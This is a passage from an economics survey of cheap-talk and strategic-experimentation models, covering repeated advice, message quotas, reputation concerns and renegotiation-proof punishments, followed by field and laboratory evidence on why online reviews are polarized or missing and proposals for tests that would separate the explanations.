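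Other work gives the planner less power. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2020) lets her show each person the record of a preselected group of predecessors instead of a bare recommendation. People can then draw their own conclusions and don't have to trust her to follow a complicated rule. The review models published in 2025 go furthest, removing the planner altogether.

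Payments can also help. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a planner with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second person, who is the hardest to persuade because the planner has no earlier success to hide his trial among. Brandl and colleagues' negative result about such payments concerns herding, where people arrive with private signals. In the models here, all information comes from trials, and the planner sees the results.

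### Lasting advisers with a bias

A lasting adviser may also want something different from what her receivers want, like the division head in Crawford and Sobel's model who always wants a little more money. If she speaks once and can't commit, she can convey only a range of possible values. Advising repeatedly can change this in several ways.

In *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission*, Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2011) model one expert who advises one decision-maker over several rounds about a state that never changes. The decision-maker acts in every round but doesn't see his payoffs until the end. If each message covers an unbroken range of states, he never learns the exact state, however long they talk. But he can learn it if the expert first groups together states that are far apart.

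The method is easiest to follow when the expert cares only about the current round and her bias d is below 1/16. When the state is 0.2 or 0.8, she first says "0.2 or 0.8", and the decision-maker chooses 0.5. Every other state belongs to a similar group with an average of 0.5, so he chooses 0.5 after any first message and the expert gains nothing by naming the wrong group. In the second round, she says which of the two states is true. If it is 0.2, she would like an action slightly above 0.2, but claiming 0.8 would raise the action far too much. The states in every group are more than 2d apart, which is enough to keep her honest.

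A patient expert would choose her first message with later rounds in mind. In Golosov and colleagues' construction, early actions therefore have to reward her for naming the right group. The decision-maker wouldn't choose these actions for their own sake, but he takes them because the expert will otherwise stop giving useful advice. Golosov and colleagues prove that complete honesty is then possible for biases up to 1/61, for certain distributions of the state, if both parties are fully patient and the relationship lasts long enough.

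Some information can get through even with a much larger bias. Golosov and colleagues imagine a piano teacher who wants parents to spend more on lessons than their child's talent justifies. With a bias of 0.256, a single conversation would be useless, but over two rounds the teacher can first tell the parents of both the least and the most talented children that they have "an interesting child", and only later reveal which of the two groups their child belongs to.

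A chain of reviewers can't use these methods. They depend on a decision-maker who accepts a poor action now in return for better advice later, but a customer who buys once has no later decision to be advised on. Golosov and colleagues cite research by Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff on dynasties, in which each generation advises the next. In that setting, full learning is impossible unless the generations' preferences agree completely.

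### Counting messages

In *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain 2026), an adviser never finds out whether anyone followed her advice, so she can't reward or punish the receiver. The state changes over time, and the receiver keeps count of her messages.

In his example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from no reform, whichever reform is good. The lawmaker enacts a reform only if it is at least 3/4 likely to be good. In a single meeting, the think tank can get no more than 1 on average. If it could reliably get more by sending some message, it would send that message whichever reform was good, and the lawmaker would stop believing the message.

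If the think tank could commit, it would recommend reform 2 whenever reform 2 was good, and in a third of the cases when reform 1 was good. Reform 2 would then be the right choice in exactly 3/4 of the cases in which the think tank recommended it. The think tank would recommend it two thirds of the time and get 5/3 on average.

Over many meetings, the lawmaker can enforce these proportions with a quota. He divides time into long blocks, acts on "reform 2" in at most two thirds of the meetings in each block, and treats any further "reform 2" as "reform 1". The think tank can't get reform 2 more often than the quota allows, and it doesn't care in which meetings that happens, so it may as well follow the rule. Jain proves that an adviser whose payoff doesn't depend on the state can always get as much this way as with full commitment.

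Jain's equilibrium is approximate because the quota can force the lawmaker to act against his own judgement near the end of a block. The loss is negligible in a long block, but the arrangement fails if the lawmaker must act in his own interest every time. Jain contrasts his result with one by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), who show that repetition gives this kind of adviser no advantage under that stricter requirement when states are independent over time.

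If the adviser cares about the state, a quota restores only part of her ability to commit, because she can still swap messages between states. In the uniform review market, this partial commitment would be enough. Suppose one reviewer rated a very large number of unrelated products and readers counted how often she used each message. The best rule uses the vague message for 17% of products and "do not buy" for 31.5%. To describe a product at 0.45 more favourably, she would have to describe another less favourably, and no such swap would raise her total payoff. Readers can't hold someone who reviews a single product to a quota, because she has no other product to swap messages with.

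### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

If the receiver later finds out the truth, he can make a simpler threat, to ignore the adviser forever if she lies. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's model of repeated meetings, this keeps a sufficiently patient adviser honest, and the receiver can use her information entirely for his own purposes. But carrying out the threat would hurt them both, so after a lie they would both prefer to start again as if it hadn't happened, and an adviser who expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

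Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore allow only arrangements in which the expert and the decision-maker never both prefer to switch to another part of the same arrangement. The decision-maker must then do at least as well while punishing the expert as he does normally. If he normally got the best possible result, he could match it during a punishment only by continuing to believe truthful reports, which would leave the expert free to lie again. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the decision-maker's payoff must stay some distance below the best possible one, however patient the two are.

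In the simplest case, a politician asks an official questions whose true answer is "no" two thirds of the time. The politician gets 1 for each correct decision, while the official wants him to decide "yes" every time. If he ignored the official, he would be right two thirds of the time. By threatening to ignore the official forever after a lie, he could always be right. But if punishments must be ones the two would not renegotiate, he can average at most 5/6 per decision.

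The official can still be completely honest, but the politician can't fully exploit her honesty. He acts on her answer only three quarters of the time and decides "yes" regardless in the remaining quarter. With a constant bias, he also compromises, by choosing an action between his own ideal and hers. Even if her bias grows without limit, he can keep his average loss close to 0.017, compared with 0.083 if he ignored her.

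### Honest advisers who don't want to look biased

Receivers know the preferences of the experts described above. Kivinen and Kuzmics distinguish their model from research in which the receiver doesn't know what the adviser wants. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), for example, an adviser may share the receiver's preferences or may be biased towards one decision. An adviser who shares the receiver's preferences can still have a reason to lie, because she wants people to listen to her in the future.

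Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased, and will advise on two products in turn. Each product is good with probability 1/2. A good product gains its buyer 1 and a bad one loses her 2, so a customer buys only if she thinks the product is good with probability at least 2/3. Assume at first that honest advisers tell the truth and biased ones always say "buy". After hearing "buy", the first customer thinks the first product is good with probability exactly 2/3, and buys.

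But the advice also changes the adviser's reputation. A biased adviser would never say "don't buy", so an adviser who says it must be honest. After "buy", the probability that the adviser is honest falls to 1/3. If the next customer knows only what the adviser said about the first product, then after a second "buy" she puts the probability that the second product is good at 0.6, which isn't high enough for her to buy it.

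Suppose the stakes are three times as high for the second product. An honest adviser who knows the first product is good can recommend it and create a gain of 1, but she will then have no influence on the second decision. If she warns against it, she gives up that gain but keeps her reputation, which is worth 3 × 1/2, or 1.5. She therefore warns people against a good product, which contradicts the assumption that honest advisers tell the truth. Morris found that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her current advice conveys no information.

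This resembles the reviewer's problem, because both advisers mislead one receiver to help later ones. But the reviewer makes a product sound better than it is so that somebody will try it, while Morris's adviser shades her advice away from whatever a biased adviser would recommend. Her problem would disappear if people knew her motives, but the reviewer's persists even though readers in Smirnov and Starkov's market know what reviewers want.

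The two motives could also conflict in the same person. An adviser who encourages people to try a doubtful product sounds like someone the seller has paid, so concern for her reputation could make her more cautious about doing so. A stranger who reviews one product and never returns doesn't have this reason to hold back.

### When the experimenters stay

Experimenters may stay in the market and talk to each other. Each may then wait for someone else to experiment, a problem that Smirnov and Starkov consider fundamentally similar to the one in the market they study. They point out that people who meet repeatedly, unlike customers who buy only once, can also reward and punish each other.

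In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) study two players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is either good for both or bad for both, and its first success proves that it is good. If both see all results, each has a reason to let the other experiment. They stop experimenting at the same belief as a single player would, although together they have twice as much to gain from the information.

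The two players can do better if each sees only her own results and they can exchange cheap-talk messages. Heidhues and colleagues show that the best symmetric pattern of experimentation can then be an equilibrium. This requires that the players start out optimistic enough and that the chance of success per trial isn't too high. Messages with two possible values are enough.

Privacy can help by keeping people from becoming discouraged too soon. Suppose a risky option succeeds in 30% of trials if it is good and never if it is bad, and both players start with a belief of 0.5 that it is good. After two failures each, their belief would be 0.19 if they had shared their results, but 0.33 if each knew only about her own failures, because the other might have succeeded. Each player would therefore be more willing to continue if results were private. She also still knows the results she withheld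 and can report them later, unlike the one-time reviewer.

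## Evidence from product reviews and laboratory experiments

If reviewers want later customers to keep experimenting, we would expect them to make mildly bad experiences sound better than they were, or leave them out, but still report very bad ones. We would expect them to distort their reviews most when later customers have a lot to learn, as with a new product, and not at all when those customers will learn about the product anyway.

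Bénabou and Vellodi point to two features of online reviews that fit this account. Extreme reviews are more common than moderate ones, and the experiences people don't report are worse on average than the ones they do. Both features are well documented, but most of the evidence suggests they have other causes.

### Missing moderate reviews

*The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) covers more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were very positive, some were negative and few were in between. The paper's experiments and surveys indicate that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review.

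The simplest explanation is that writing takes effort, so people with nothing striking to say don't bother. In a laboratory experiment by Lafky (2014), participants were more likely to share extreme opinions when reviewing was costly than when it was free.

People may also intend to write a review and forget. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) tested this with a European travel website in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* Over four months in 2017, they randomly assigned customers to get an email asking for a hotel review one, two, five or nine days after their trip. About 19% of the 189,842 bookings led to a review. Among reviews written on the first day after a trip, 55% were extreme if the customer had already received the email and 61% if not.

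The email contained no new information about what later travellers needed to know, so it gave customers with moderate experiences no reason to start posting if they had kept quiet for those travellers' sake. At least some moderate reviews therefore seem to be missing because customers forgot or lacked time.

However, the study doesn't rule out strategic silence about mildly bad stays. On the website's scale from 1 to 6, Brandes and colleagues counted 1, 2, 3 and 6 as extreme, and 4 and 5 as moderate. The moderate ratings presumably came mostly from satisfied guests, who in the theory have no reason to hide anything. A mildly disappointed guest would probably have given a 3, which only about 6% of reviewers did, or a 4 if she wanted to be encouraging.

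Employer reviews show the same general pattern. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, a draft of an article published in 2021, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues analysed 188,623 reviews from Glassdoor. The site asks visitors to contribute a review or other content before they can read more than a few entries. Voluntary reviewers were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star, and 4.3 points more likely to give five, than people who reviewed right after this request. The difference changed how some industries ranked. For example, consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews but below it in the voluntary ones.

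### Missing bad reviews

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that eBay buyers are reluctant to share negative experiences. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) estimated the size of this effect. In their model, sellers are of high or low quality and buyers have good or bad experiences. A buyer is more likely to leave a rating if her experience changed her opinion of the seller a lot. She may also be more willing to share good news than bad.

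Hui and colleagues took some of the model's numbers from a survey of 1,000 American online shoppers, who on average thought that 69% of new eBay sellers were of high quality. The shoppers expected a good experience 88% of the time with a high-quality seller and 49% of the time with a low-quality one. They chose the remaining numbers to match eBay data on sellers who first listed something in March 2011. With these numbers, a buyer who learns nothing new leaves a rating with probability 0.74 after a good experience and 0.07 after a bad one.

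For a new seller's first sale, these numbers imply that 77% of satisfied buyers and 19% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Dissatisfied buyers make up 24% of all first buyers but 52% of those who leave no rating. If the first buyer leaves no rating, the probability that the seller is of high quality falls from 0.69 to 0.56, so silence is bad news about the seller, as in Bénabou and Vellodi's model.

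However, the effect is much larger than strategic silence would produce in that model. If dissatisfied eBay buyers were as willing to leave ratings as satisfied ones, another 14% of first buyers would report a bad experience. In the earlier example of verifiable disclosure, which isn't calibrated to eBay, only about 1% of first customers deliberately kept quiet when half of all customers could report, and 3.5% when 90% could.

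Many eBay buyers also have little strategic reason to keep quiet. If a seller will make dozens more sales whatever one buyer writes, later buyers will learn about the seller anyway, so the theory predicts that the buyer will be honest. Among sellers with at least 86 sales in their first year, buyers left a neutral or negative public rating after 1.1% of sales, but gave at least one low score on an anonymous form about delivery and other details after 1.9%. The two measures cover different things, but the gap suggests that some buyers dislike criticizing a seller in public.

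Fear of retaliation could explain this reluctance, although eBay had already stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Buyers may instead dislike criticizing sellers. Hui and colleagues also cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood (2008) that eBay buyers were satisfied with 81.5% of transactions and mildly dissatisfied with 17.4%. Since few buyers leave neutral or negative ratings, most mild dissatisfaction must go unreported. The theory predicts roughly this, but mildly dissatisfied buyers may also stay silent because they have the least reason to risk an unpleasant exchange with the seller.

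Hui and colleagues found more direct evidence that buyers leave ratings when they have new information to share. Some buyers give a negative rating by mistake and later ask eBay to remove it. After such a mistake, other buyers became about 4 percentage points more likely to rate the seller. Most of the additional ratings were positive, which is hard to explain if the mistake only encouraged other dissatisfied buyers to complain. Hui and colleagues suggest that the mistake made buyers less certain about the seller, so each experience taught them more.

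Buyers also left fewer ratings as sellers became more established. With controls for the seller, month and product type, the probability of a rating fell by 0.39 percentage points for every ten additional sales. In Bénabou and Vellodi's model, strategic silence disappears as a seller's reputation approaches certainty, which should make ratings slightly more common. Any such effect on eBay was smaller than the effect of buyers losing interest in repeating what everybody already knew.

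Fake reviews and the selection of buyers don't seem to explain this decline. eBay ties ratings to transactions, which makes it costly for new sellers to have friends buy from them and leave ratings. New sellers were also less likely to sell their items, whereas purchases by friends would have made sales more likely. In auctions, the gap between the two highest bids, a rough measure of how much the winner gains, didn't shrink as sellers made more sales. It probably would have shrunk if early buyers had been more willing to leave ratings because they were unusually keen on the products.

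Hui and colleagues estimate that after 25 sales, readers can identify a seller's quality with more than 95% accuracy. Readers would learn faster if dissatisfied buyers left feedback more often. The simulated sellers keep selling whatever their ratings are, so a bad review never ends learning, and the result need not contradict the theory's case for withholding mildly bad news.

### When somebody pays for the review

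Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, set up two eBay sellers and sold identical USB drives for about $4 each. They offered some buyers a rebate of $1 or $2 for leaving feedback, whether positive or negative. They shipped some drives immediately and others two weeks late.

| Shipping and rebate | Sales | Buyers who left feedback | Negative or neutral share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
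| Fast, none | 46 | 76% | 0% |
| Fast, $1 | 29 | 79% | 0% |
| Fast, $2 | 15 | 93% | 0% |
| Slow, none | 20 | 60% | 42% |
| Slow, $1 | 16 | 75% | 25% |
| Slow, $2 | 15 | 73% | 9% |

The rebates seem to have made buyers more forgiving of slow shipping. But the drop from 42% to 9% was from five of twelve buyers to one of eleven, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The published version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (2015) interprets buyers' behaviour as reciprocity, returning good or bad treatment in kind.

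A payment from the seller doesn't change what later buyers could learn from another purchase. If it makes reviews kinder, reviewers may be inflating them out of gratitude, without wanting to encourage experimentation. The study therefore provides little evidence about how reviewers would respond to a payment from the platform, which would give them no reason to be grateful to the seller.

Marinescu and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of altruism itself. They asked 639 online workers about their main employers, requiring some to give a rating and letting others decline. They offered some of them money and asked others to think about how their review would help people choose a job.

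Without any incentive, two thirds of those who could decline gave a rating. The draft reports an average of 2.30 stars for this group and 4.02 for those who had to answer, but the first figure seems to count people who declined as zeros, since the statistical test covers all 108 people in the two groups. Without the zeros, the average is about 3.45, so voluntary ratings were still lower, but by about 0.6 stars instead of 1.7.

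The appeal to help others raised participation from 67% to 82%, but the difference was only marginally significant. Among people who had to answer, the appeal lowered the ratings. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that people become cautious when they think of others, because they don't want to lead anyone into a bad choice.

If altruism generally led people to exaggerate, we would expect the opposite. But the theory predicts exaggeration only when an honest review would end experimentation, and one mediocre rating is unlikely to stop people from joining a large employer.

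### What reviewers say about their motives

The evidence for the theory's assumption of altruistic reporting comes largely from surveys. Smirnov and Starkov cite one from 2020 in which wanting to help other consumers was among the most common reasons for writing a review. Trustpilot, which published it, runs a review website and benefits if people believe that reviewers mean well. Respondents may also prefer answers that flatter them. Bénabou and Vellodi cite a survey in which helping others and expressing an opinion were both leading motives. They acknowledge that the patterns their model produces could also arise if reviewers want to express themselves, writing takes effort, and they prefer to say positive things.

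Reviewers who sincerely want to help other customers may not be behaving strategically. They may only want to warn others about bad products. Researchers can't tell from answers to a general question about helping whether a reviewer would also mislead one customer to inform the rest.

There is better evidence that readers are sceptical, as the theory assumes. Shoppers in Hui and colleagues' survey expected a bad experience 12% of the time even with a high-quality seller, although about 97% of ratings in the eBay data were positive. In a small follow-up survey by Marinescu and colleagues, participants recognized that people with moderate experiences are less likely to post a review, and considered moderate reviews more representative. Readers who know this can partly correct for missing reviews, but they can't tell why a particular customer didn't post one.

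### Laboratory evidence

Laboratory experiments can reveal motives that people might not admit in a survey. In one experiment described in *Three Essays on Online Ratings and Auction Theory*, participants rated products out of concern for both buyers and sellers. Concern for sellers is a rival explanation for inflated reviews, since a reviewer may rate a product generously to spare the seller, even if she would not recommend it to a friend.

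Smirnov and Starkov also cite experiments on observational learning by March and Ziegelmeyer (2020) and by Peng, Rao and colleagues (2017) as evidence of altruism. This altruism affects people's own choices, so the evidence supports the assumption that people review altruistically but also counts against the assumption that they buy selfishly. Smirnov and Starkov mention Falk and Szech's (2013) evidence that people behave less morally in markets, which makes selfish purchases more plausible.

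The theory also requires people to consider how a message affects more than one person. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov studied games in which one sender addresses several receivers. Adding a receiver changed communication as the theory of such games predicts, and departures from it tended to disappear as participants gained experience. This suggests that people can learn to take a second audience into account, but most reviewers write about a given product only once, so they get little practice.

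People may also be more honest than the theory of cheap talk assumes. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders reveal more than it predicts. If reviewers do the same, vagueness should spread less far. Suppose half the people in a narrow conflict region honestly wrote "do not buy" and everyone else behaved as before. The weakest recommendation would then have to reach only about 70% as far above the buying cutoff to remain credible, because fewer pessimists would use it.

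### Data that could separate the explanations

The main difficulty with field data is that researchers see the reviews but not the experiences behind them. They would need a separate measure of those experiences, such as a confidential questionnaire that does not affect the product's public score. They could then check which experiences are missing from the reviews and what would lead people to report them.

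| Explanation | Experiences that are missing or sound too good | Change that should make reviews more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to encourage experimentation | Those just bad enough to stop the next purchase | An independent test that later customers will see anyway |
| Effort or forgetting | Those that taught the reviewer little | Reminders and shorter forms |
| Fear of the seller, or dislike of criticizing | Bad ones, including the worst | Anonymity |
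| Gratitude to the seller | Bad ones that followed a favour | No rebates or gifts from the seller |
| Fake reviews | None, but invented reviews add extreme ratings | Proof of purchase |
| Selection of buyers | Those of people who expected to dislike the product and never bought it | Free samples for randomly chosen people |

Price changes would provide another test. In the market with H = 3, L = 0, σ = 4 and a starting belief of 0.5, customers want to hide or improve experiences with a utility just below −2.2 when the price is 1. Raising the price to 1.2 raises the belief needed to buy from 0.333 to 0.4, which moves this range to just below −0.7. If customers stay silent only because they have learned too little to make writing worthwhile, the missing experiences should have a utility around 1.5 at both prices, because a utility of 1.5 doesn't change anyone's belief. The measure of experience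 would have to exclude the price, since people often rate value for money. Hui and colleagues cite a study by Luca and Reshef (2021) in which higher prices led to lower ratings.

A laboratory experiment could test the motive directly. One participant would receive information about a product and advise a second, who would decide whether to try it. In one version, a third participant would learn more about the product only if the second tried it. In the other, the third would receive equally good information either way. The theory predicts exaggeration only in the first version. Effort, gratitude and fear of a seller would be the same in both, so they couldn't explain a difference.

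The experimenters would have to choose the information carefully, because very few participants would reach the conflict region by chance. They could also vary how they pay the adviser. If her pay depended on how well the other two did, the experiment would test whether people recognize when a small exaggeration helps the group. If she received a fixed fee, it would also test whether people care enough about strangers to mislead one of them to help another.
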